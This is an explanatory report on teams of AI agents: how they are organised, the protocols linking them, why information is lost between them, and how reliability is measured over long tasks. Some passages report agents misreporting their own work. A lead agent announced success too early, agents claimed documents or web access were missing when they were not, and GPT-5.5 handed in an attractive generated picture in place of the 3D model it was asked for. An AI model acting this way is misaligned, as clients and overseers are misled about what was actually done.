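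A company with a deadline may care more about time than tokens, and teams of agents finish work faster than a single agent. *RoboTeam* (2026) tested agents that control groups of robot arms. Given enough time, a single agent completed about as many tasks as the teams did, but within six hours it completed 14 while the teams completed 22 or 23. On jobs with the most arms, the typical task took the single agent 22 hours and took a hierarchy of agents 5.5 hours. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain is possible only if at least three-quarters of the job can be divided among agents working in parallel.

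The hierarchy was fast, but it needed 471 messages in a typical task. An adaptive system that added agents only when there was work to share needed 184 messages and about half the tokens, and was only slightly slower. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in web development, where tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

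### Building software with many agents

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the team's structure in advance. In two software projects from early 2026, the developers had to change how the agents worked when something broke.

In January Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that hundreds of agents had built a web browser in about a week. They wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor didn't publish the cost, but it said its experiments had used trillions of tokens.

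Cursor's first teams of agents had no orchestrator. Wilson Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had equal status and picked their own tasks, which they noted in a shared file. An agent had to lock this file before changing it, and some failed to unlock it afterward. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because most were waiting. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe improvements, and none took on the hard parts of the browser.

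Cursor next tried giving agents separate roles, and then put one agent in charge. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this agent had to plan, assign, review, merge and decide when the project was finished. It stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and announced success too early.

The design that lasted was a hierarchy. A planner at the top is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand parts of the project to other planners, which can divide them further. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and sends a report, including any uncertainties, to the planner that assigned it.

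Two of Cursor's quality controls slowed the work. With hundreds of agents working at once, a single agent that checked and merged all their changes became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. Cursor also required error-free code at every step at first, but then one typing mistake could stop the whole project as agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote one another's repairs. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggested a cleanup before release.

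In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes a smaller team of agents at Anthropic. In two weeks, 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux operating system. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

Carlini used no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software made the second choose another. A similar method failed at Cursor, where all the agents had to lock the same file instead of only their own tasks. Carlini's agents also had hundreds of failing tests to choose from, so they rarely needed the same one.

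That changed when they started on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini, not the agents, found a way to divide the job. He used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files from the new compiler. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

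The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all optimizations switched off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones until Carlini added stricter automatic tests.

In July Cursor measured how much the organization of agents matters. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a test in which an older and a newer version of Cursor's system, using the same models, rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. After four hours, the newer system's rebuilds passed between 73 and 85 percent of a hidden set of test queries, and the older system's passed between 11 and 77 percent.

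In one pair of runs, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where two agents' changes to the same file clash. The new one had fewer than 1,000. Two planners in the old system sometimes built the same component in different ways without knowing of each other. Managers would recognize most of the new system's remedies. It required planners to make sure that no two groups of workers decided the same question, and it recorded decisions in shared documents. When changes did clash, a neutral agent resolved the conflict.

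The cost depended mainly on which model did the routine work. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. One with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheap Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Every combination eventually passed all the tests. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in web research, where capable workers mattered more than a capable orchestrator. The tasks probably explain the difference, since a cheap model can follow a precise coding instruction, but a research agent has to judge what it finds.

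### Teams of 1,000 and 10,000 agents

The largest documented team of the second half of 2026 worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question open for about 90 years. According to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification. That is roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the cost of computation in the millions of dollars. It also reports that two mathematicians suspect their own drafts, entered into OpenAI's coding program, influenced the work.

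People set the goal and changed the direction once. The 10,000 agents organized the rest themselves and sent 2.7 million messages, according to ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), which summarizes an essay on the run. That is 270 messages per agent, or about three an hour. The agents form nearly 50 million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, most pairs never exchanged any, and the agents can't have worked as one big discussion.

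*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had one lead agent and 999 helpers write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents received 60 statements to prove and a shared database where they could claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The work took 28.7 hours. No researcher intervened, although the lead agent received 19 automated reminders of how much time remained.

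In September, dozens of agents needed 11 days and about six billion tokens to prove the same theorem, with a researcher's guidance and a platform designed for formal mathematics. Early attempts in that project failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The November team used a third as many tokens, but it had a better model and started with 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. The comparison therefore overstates how much the change in organization helped.

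These teams are far larger than Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest is useful. The researchers tested at most nine agents and concluded that, under a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four leaves each agent too little for its own reasoning. But OpenAI and Anthropic didn't limit a whole team to one agent's budget, and a large proof contains thousands of smaller statements that agents can prove separately.

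Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mainly increases speed, and that the benefit on harder problems diminishes quickly. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't refute this, because OpenAI used an unreleased model as well as a huge team of agents, and nobody has published what that model could have done alone with more time. But coordinating a company may not require harder thinking than its managers already do, so the added speed could be enough.

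### Work that no test can check

Cursor and OpenAI expect agents to take on entire projects in software first and then in other professions, according to Fortune (2026). Both sell such agents. Their successes so far came with help that most departments can't offer.

In software and formal mathematics, programs can check work quickly and easily. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and SQLite's test collection contains millions of queries with known answers. Carlini wrote that the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents solve the wrong problem. For the pump's price change, a program can check the margin calculation in a second, but not the estimate of lost orders. The company can compare that estimate with actual losses only months after January 1, and even then a competitor's discount may be the real cause of those losses.

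The agents also had detailed instructions for what to build. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, points out that both the compiler and the browser relied on existing specifications. Few companies have specifications that detailed for how sales, finance and legal should agree on a price. Chris Lattner, who has designed compilers and programming languages, reviewed Carlini's compiler and similarly concluded that AI was automating the writing of code, which made design and judgment more important (Willison, 2026).

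Mistakes in software are also easier to catch and undo. Each worker has its own copy of the code, and the version-control system reports when two changes to the same lines conflict. But if a sales agent promises a customer the old price while a legal agent sends notice of the new one, no program reports a conflict, and the company can't take back a letter that the customer has read. Tolerating a steady number of errors, as Cursor did, would work for a draft budget but not for payroll.

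The financial benchmark and Anthropic's research system show that teams of agents can also do work other than software. In both, agents read and summarized material, and mistakes did no damage before somebody saw the result. The American manufacturer spent much of the 5,025 hours of its annual price change on this kind of work. Cost probably wouldn't stop a company from using agents for it, since even the most expensive SQLite run cost about as much as a few hundred hours of office work.

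On the benchmark of common business activities, teams of agents had almost no advantage over a single agent. That benchmark is a better guide to steps that change something, such as updating a record, so the result suggests that adding agents will help most with preparing decisions and much less with carrying them out. The weaker reading of Suleyman's forecast could still hold, because a single agent could move work between departments if it had access to all of their systems.

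## Sharing information between agents, software and departments

An agent that carries the pump's price change between departments needs access to their software, and a team of agents also needs to exchange messages. In either case, the agents would need a shared record of facts and company decisions, for instance that the new price is $430, that finance approved it on October 20 and that two customers keep the old price until March. By late 2026 there were widely supported standards for exchanging messages and accessing software, but not for the shared record.

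### From an agent to a database

A protocol is an agreed format that agents and software use to exchange requests and results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Without a standard, a company that wants five kinds of agent to use 20 programs may have to build 100 connections. With MCP, it needs one client for each kind of agent and one server for each program, or 25 components in total. Each server offers its program's functions in the standard format.

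A pricing agent might need to find out which customers are entitled to 60 days' notice. Its client asks the contract database's server for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain English description and the inputs it needs. The client puts this list into the model's context window, and the model picks the search tool and fills in the product and the type of clause. The model has no direct access to the database, so the client sends the call to the server, which runs the search. The client then adds the result (say, 212 contracts with customer numbers and notice periods) to the context window.

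In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the client and server first opened a session, in which the server could keep track of earlier calls. The July 28, 2026 version removed sessions, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. If a job takes several calls, the server can issue a handle, such as the number of a draft price list, and the agent sends it back with the next call. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a server that handles each request independently is easier to copy onto more machines when traffic grows. But the agent now has to keep track of more. If the draft's number drops out of its context window and isn't saved elsewhere, the agent can't continue the draft.

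### From one agent to another

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is a protocol for communication between agents, including those built by different companies. Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Suppose the legal department bought its agent from another supplier. The pricing agent reads the legal agent's card, which lists contract review, and requests every contract that limits a price increase on January 1. The legal agent opens a task and reports whether the task is in progress, waiting for an answer or finished. It may send back a question, such as whether to include contracts still under negotiation. When the task is finished, it returns a file, perhaps a table of customers and deadlines.

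A2A doesn't cover how the legal agent got its answer. The Agentic AI Foundation makes this point with a similar example of a planning agent that delegates a route to a vendor's agent it has had no previous contact with. Leaving this out lets suppliers keep their methods private, but the pricing agent can't tell from the exchange whether the legal agent read the contracts or only an old list of them.

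Both protocols also leave their users to define words such as "customer". A retail chain that signs one contract, orders for 12 shops and pays from two accounts may be one customer to legal, 12 to sales and two to finance. If the legal agent reports that one customer is entitled to notice, the sales agent may match that customer only to the shop at the head office's address and charge the other 11 shops $430 too early. Every message would still be correctly formatted. The usual remedy is a shared customer number and a written definition, which the departments have to negotiate before any agent can use them.

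In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) describe repeatedly running into this limit in tests at Salesforce, which sells customer databases and agents. They write that "nothing in the protocol reconciles what two agents believe or file". An agent could mention a fact in conversation and still leave it out of the form it submitted. When the researchers replaced A2A with a plain message relay, results didn't systematically change. This suggests that A2A saves a company programming by making agents compatible, but doesn't help them understand one another any better.

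### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. A2A joined on August 17, 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, with Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP among the founding members, and IBM had merged its competing protocol into A2A. Direct competitors are more likely to build on a standard that none of them can change alone. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026 and added signed agent cards, which let an agent check cryptographically who published a card.

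The foundation counts more than 150 organizations behind A2A, as did the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* in April. An organization's support may range from a logo to a working product. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. The foundation also mentions supply chains and financial services, but it describes in most detail two uses that are not much like coordinating an insurer's departments: Huawei's phone assistant, which hands tasks to agents inside apps such as WeChat, and online shopping with PayPal.

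Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, called the July version of MCP the biggest update since its launch. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates* described the release candidate as "already being widely adopted", and Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* introduced customers who run the new version in production. Both companies sell hosting for MCP servers, so they have reason to be enthusiastic. Still, a company connecting agents to its software in late 2026 doesn't have to invent a format or rely on one supplier's.

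### How agents lose the thread

An agent with access to every file can't take them all into account. If each of the manufacturer's 1,400 customers has a 20-page contract with 500 words a page, the contracts contain 14 million words. A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 English words, so the contracts would fill it almost 19 times. The agent therefore has to select which files to read or work from summaries, and whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later.

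*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost between two agents. A planner read a task's full requirements but couldn't change any files, while an executor could change the files but got only a short brief and the planner's messages. Over 792 runs, the planner's messages contained on average 79 percent of the key terms in the requirements, and the executor's commands and their results contained only 24 percent. The true loss is probably smaller, because an agent can follow an instruction without repeating its words. But much of the loss came after the planner had passed the information on, so better summaries alone wouldn't have prevented it.

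Records also go out of date while agents are using them. For example, one coding agent might change how a component works while another keeps building on the old version and a third reports that the old tests pass. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions copies of code that were hundreds of changes behind the main version. It also describes an incident at the AI company Prime Intellect, where an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes in shared code and suspected its own helper agents. The agent instructed its advisory agents to read without making changes.

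In Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, lead agents often submitted the final result before the agents they had asked could reply, and the problem got worse as teams grew. Others wrote that a document had not been provided when an agent they had never contacted had it. One agent preparing an antitrust case reported that an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet were missing when other agents had them, and a lawyer reading the result would have had no reason to look for them.

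### Two coding agents on one job

When two agents change the same item, each may do its own part correctly and the combined result may still fail. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in January with 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source projects. Each task paired two compatible features that touch overlapping code, such as making images editable and adding a backup function to the same process. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code, but the two could message each other at any time. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

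Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced the number of clashing edits. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan at the very start had conflicts in 29.4 percent of cases, compared with 51.5 percent for the rest. But pairs that could exchange messages succeeded no more often than pairs that couldn't. In one case the agents agreed precisely on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Departments can make the same mistake. Sales and finance might agree on who fills in which column of the price list, but one enters prices with tax and the other without.

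Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had clearly announced what it was doing, and its partner went on as if it hadn't. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26 percent, communication broke down, for instance when a question went unanswered.

In May the CooperBench project (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.5, this time with the pairs sharing their code through Git, a version-control program. It also tested teams in which one agent led and merged both features into one version, and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. In September Du and colleagues published results for 47 of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Their system, Relic, has no permanent leader, but its agents make shared rules that software enforces.

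| Test | Model | One agent | Two agents, no added structure | Two agents with shared records or rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues, January | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50% | 25% | Not tested |
| CooperBench, May | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| Du and colleagues, September | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% | 60% |

In September, organized pairs beat a single agent by only two tasks out of 47, which could easily be chance. They beat unorganized pairs using the same model by 28 tasks to 13, which is much less likely to be chance. So the January result probably depended largely on how the agents were organized. It also came from a flawed set of tasks, since Du and colleagues found that 183 of the 652 were broken and had to exclude them from their own full run.

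In the May test, 32 percent of the unorganized pairs, which had no leader, ended up with identical code from both agents, because they had copied each other's changes until one of the two features disappeared. Organized teams had more clashing edits than unorganized pairs, but the leader resolved most of them. Combining the two features was harder than writing them, and the usual reason a team failed was that the merged code didn't run at all.

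### A catalog of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures of every kind in seven multi-agent systems. It classifies 1,642 recorded runs using a list of 14 failure modes developed with the help of six expert annotators. About 44 percent of the failures came from the design of the system, such as agents repeating finished steps or failing to recognize when to stop. About 32 percent came from interactions between agents, and the remaining 24 percent from checking the result.

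Agents withheld information or ignored what another agent had told them in fewer than 3 percent of the failures. Far more often, an agent's action didn't match its own reasoning. Cemri and colleagues therefore didn't expect MCP or A2A to fix these errors, and the Salesforce experiment with the plain relay later supported this view.

That study used systems built on models that are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the classification with the models of late 2026. The closest study is by Shekkizhar and colleagues, who recorded more than 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and others in 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service and contract negotiation. Each agent had its own files and access rights and worked for its own person or company, so the 20 failure modes they found can't be directly compared with the earlier 14. Their study shows which failures still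 occur, but not how often. Software did much of the labeling, and the researchers checked only part of it by hand.

They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but when one agent wrongly said that it had no access to the web, the whole team accepted this and stopped trying. In January, Khatua and colleagues had suspected the opposite problem, that models trained to be wary of unproven claims trust their partners too little. Both problems may be real, because an agent that doesn't work out what a statement means for its own task can fail to build on a true statement and also fail to question a false one.

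The agents that succeeded in joint filings compared their two copies before submitting them to make sure every line matched. Office workers have long done this, and a company can require it of agents without waiting for better models.

### What a common record costs

The simplest remedy for lost information is a file or database that every agent reads and updates. In the May test, CooperBench removed parts of the team's setup one at a time. With everything in place, teams passed 31 of 50 tasks. Without the shared task list they passed 20 of 48, and without the scratchpad 15 of 46. Removing the formal protocol for working together did no harm, and it saved time because the leader no longer spent turns reminding the other agent to mark items as done.

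Organizing agents this way takes time. The typical organized team needed 4 minutes and 23 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes and 50 seconds for a single agent, and the leader spent half of the team's time working alone to merge and test. The added expense can be small. *OpenCollab* (2026), a system for teams of coding agents, solved 68.9 percent of a set of programming problems in its two-agent mode, at 47 cents per problem, and 63.2 percent in its basic mode, at 41 cents.

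A shared record also needs a rule for simultaneous changes. A lock lets one agent write while the others wait, as happened at Cursor. If a pricing agent locked the price list for a whole pricing season, nobody could correct a typing error in it. With version control, agents don't have to wait, but they have more changes to merge, and contradictions between different documents go undetected.

Retrieval is used when records are too large for the context window. A search program finds the passages that seem relevant to a question and passes only those to the model. This takes little computation, but any passage the search misses never reaches the model, and an old version of a contract may match the question better than the amendment that replaced it. A record that agents can rely on therefore has to include who made each decision, when, and which earlier entry it replaces. Keeping such entries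 up to date is tedious, and project coordinators now do it as part of their job.

Long-term memory stores notes from past jobs for later use. *Continual Learning Bench*, a test in six fields including database queries and demand forecasting, found that leaving earlier experience in the context window worked better than systems designed to manage memory. The systems often drew too much from their latest observations or failed to apply what they had learned. This is a problem for companies because the context window eventually runs out of space.

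Du and colleagues tried to preserve something closer to an organization's routines. In Relic, agents that repeatedly run into the same problem can propose a rule, which takes effect once it passes a check and is approved. In one project, after several changes had broken other agents' work, the agents adopted a rule requiring a review and current test results before any change to a shared interface could be merged. Software then enforced the rule 211 times. The Relic team accepted 118 pieces of code and merged 76 sets of changes into the main version. An ordinary team in the same project accepted 168 pieces but merged only two sets.

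The rules also helped new agents that had no memory of earlier work. These agents passed 25.4 percent of the tests without the rules, 34.6 percent with the rules as text to read, and 41.2 percent when software also enforced the rules. The added gain from enforcement is uncertain and could be less than one percentage point. Across 360 runs in several configurations, Relic completed 19.8 percent of the groups of related requirements, and a comparable team without such rules completed 14.1 percent, so most of the work remained unfinished either way. Relic also used about 70 percent more tokens. Rules can help agents remember, but someone has to remove those that no longer fit to keep the company from becoming bureaucratic.

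### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

All these remedies assume that the information is in the company's files. The person who coordinates the price change also knows that the head of IT turns down requests by email but grants them over coffee, that one large customer will accept an increase if its buyer hears of it before the letter arrives, and that the vice-president means no when saying "fine". Such things go unrecorded because they aren't worth writing down or would be embarrassing in writing. People also have skills they struggle to put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

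No study seems to have measured how much of coordinators' knowledge is missing from company records. It is probably a lot in companies like the manufacturer, where most of the cost of a price change went to conversations and negotiations with customers. Assistants that transcribe meetings will capture more of this knowledge, but people who know they are being recorded may have their frank conversations elsewhere. Departments that slant what they tell one another also have no reason to be more candid with an agent.

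Much of a coordinator's unwritten knowledge is about whom to ask. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this indirectly in 224 legal scenarios, where a lead agent had to assemble a document from material held by other agents. Every agent could look up the others in a directory. The lead agent usually wrote to the right agent when the assignment specified who had a missing document, but otherwise it often wrote to nobody and worked around the gap. In one case it dismissed the others as specialists "with no role in this deliverable". A good human coordinator would have suspected that a file was missing and started calling people.

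In another group of scenarios, new specialist agents joined the team over time, which often disrupted a division of labor that had worked before. Real departments gain and lose people every month. An organization chart helps by showing who is responsible for contracts, but it doesn't show who remembers why the company gave a customer special terms in 2019.

### Learning on the job

A new employee doesn't know these things either, but picks them up over a year or two. Suleyman's forecast includes agents that learn over time, so it assumes they can do something similar.

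After deployment, an agent can learn by keeping notes on its experience and reading them before the next job, or by having its developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared the two methods on four benchmarks in November. Keeping experience in the context window produced the largest gain by itself. Adding one kind of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights based on results that a program can check, improved the average further. Notes also have the practical advantage that people can read, correct and delete them.

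IBM researchers read hundreds of records of agents at work for *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) and found that the agents seldom failed for lack of knowledge. They had information about a user's contacts but picked the wrong one, or were able to return an answer but did so when nobody had asked a question. The same errors kept recurring, and they look easier to correct with notes than a lack of judgment would be.

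Agents can get the feedback they need to improve from ordinary work, such as when a customer complains or a manager changes a draft. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that this feedback was enough for agents to improve without any change to their weights. The stored lessons also helped when a different model used them. A company could therefore replace its model every few months without losing these lessons, which matters when models change as fast as they did in 2026.

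Other results look better than they are. In *XferAgent* (2026), agents that shared their experience went through the same 165 questions three times, and the share they had solved at least once rose from 56.4 to 74.6 percent. Agents without memory solved 52.1 percent, but they got only one attempt. Even an agent that learned nothing would solve more questions in three attempts than in one. More broadly, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) argue in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that most reported improvements come from tuning an agent once on a fixed set of tasks, which doesn't test whether it keeps improving as new work arrives.

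In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, agents with stored experience spent less time looking things up but sometimes skipped checks that the current task needed. For example, an agent that found no obstacles in a customer's contract last year may not open it this year, and so miss a notice clause that the customer's lawyers have since added. Combining experience with reinforcement learning reduced this problem in the study, but that training needs results that a program can check, and effects such as a customer's irritation are hard to measure.

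Companies will also have to limit what their agents learn from one another, because the most useful lesson about a customer may be one that other departments aren't allowed to see. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a support agent should learn from refunds and complaints without passing on customers' data.

Agents also get few chances to learn tasks that a company does infrequently. An agent that answers support requests may get thousands of corrections a month. But the manufacturer revised its list prices once a year, so an agent that began coordinating the revision in 2027 would go through it only twice before the latest deadline of Suleyman's forecast, in February 2029. Agents could practice on records of earlier years, but those records omit what people never wrote down. By 2029 agents may have learned much about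 a company's daily handoffs but very little about a decision like the 25 percent price cut, which comes up perhaps once a decade.

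## Reliability over long chains of work

An agent that has every file it needs still makes mistakes, and in a long process one mistake, such as a misread notice period, can spoil the result. An agent that seems dependable for an hour may therefore fail at a job that takes three months.

### How errors add up

Suppose a process has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the odds in the others. The process succeeds only if every step does, which has probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per step, the accuracy Suleyman said consumers needed, an agent gets through 20 steps without a mistake 82 percent of the time, but through 100 steps only 37 percent of the time. At 80 percent, the level he called useless, it would get through 20 steps about once in 87 attempts.

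The test for the weaker reading of Suleyman's forecast allows exceptions in fewer than 5 percent of cases. If each case takes 100 steps, an agent working without checks could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps to pass.

Few employees are that accurate, so companies have somebody check the work. Suppose a second agent checks every step and catches nine mistakes in ten, and the first agent corrects them. Then only one step in 1,000 goes wrong, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. This works only if the first agent can fix the mistakes the checker finds. If the checker instead alerts a person every time, the results are just as good, but the person has to step in on about 60 percent of cases, far above the 5 percent.

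### Where the formula misleads

The formula does not define a step. An agent that is 99 percent reliable per mouse click is only about 90 percent reliable over ten clicks, so a figure such as "99 percent accurate" means little without the amount of work it covers.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes 100 price changes of 100 steps each, with 100 mistakes in total. If the mistakes were scattered at random, they would put errors in about 63 of the price changes. But if ten unusual price changes account for ten mistakes each, the other 90 are flawless. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports this kind of clustering in software tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed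 results on the rest. Having an agent retry the cases it always fails won't help, but a company that knows which cases those are can send them to people.

Agents can also repair many of their mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a program sees a test fail and tries something else, so a run of 1,000 steps can include dozens of mistakes and still succeed. In the price change, an agent can correct a wrong margin without consequences until legal sends the notices. If only five of the 100 steps are irreversible, a person could check only those five. But they would have to look beyond the letter itself, because it wouldn't show that the notice period had been misread.

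The 90 percent figure also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's. A checker that uses the same model may misread the same clause. If it shares a third of the agent's mistakes and catches nine in ten of the rest, four steps in 1,000 still go wrong, and the success rate over 100 steps falls to 67 percent.

The best evidence on this comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents do real freelance projects and people judge whether a client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an agent that opens and inspects the files as a client would. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3 percent of older models' work, as the human judges had. Among newer models, it then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects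 and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas the human judges had accepted 6.3 and 8.3 percent, respectively.

In one project, a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead. An agent checking the work can notice this only by opening the model in the design software and looking at the shapes. Agents are still weak at operating such software, so the checker fails at the same thing as the worker.

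Agents in the same test tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so the researchers added a critic agent that reviewed each project against the client's instructions and sent it back for revision. This improved the results. An agent can apparently find particular faults without being able to tell when the work is good enough to send.

### How METR measures time horizons

Nobody knows the error rate per step of a typical office process. METR measures something easier to observe, which is how long a task can get before an agent starts to fail at it. It first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates.) An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

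P(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where P is the probability that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. It describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

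The horizon shrinks quickly if the agent has to succeed more often. *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. If mistakes came at a constant, independent rate, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or 44 minutes. The wider gap fits the clustering of failures, because the agent fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

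Extending GPT-5's curve to a 99 percent success rate gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but that estimate is too unreliable to take seriously. METR (2026) explained in January that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. Even the 80 percent horizon is uncertain. The curve has only two parameters, so improvement on very long tasks can make a model appear worse at the 80 percent level.

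The trend is much clearer than any single estimate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January, METR wrote that the horizon had then risen about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to more than 20. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

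METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

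Some doublings of the horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than extending it from three minutes to 30. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the sixfold rise, because that rise started from roughly 50 minutes.

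If agents could complete 16-hour software tasks with 50 percent success in May 2026, they would reach the same success rate on tasks of 167 hours, a working month, in May 2027 at the recent pace of improvement or in spring 2028 at the older pace. If the gap between the task lengths they can complete at 50 and 80 percent success stays as wide as it was for GPT-5, they would reach 80 percent on month-long tasks between January 2028 and October 2029. That range includes February 2029, the last deadline of Suleyman's forecast, but an insurer would require a success rate far above 80 percent for claims payments.

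### Why software is an imperfect guide to office work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that grades the result. The people whose completion times set the task lengths had no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and an experienced employee might need much less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

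Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In mid-2025, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating programs on a screen than for software and reasoning tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Agents have since become far better at operating programs. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. That is still more than a quarter short of a full score on a skill that office clerks use all day.

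On the Remote Labor Index, models succeeded about as often on projects that took a professional many hours as on short ones, or slightly more often. They finished some coding and digital art in minutes, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. If office work is like this, an agent's success will depend less on how many steps a task has than on whether the task includes a kind of step the agent can't do. In the price change, that step might be estimating lost orders.

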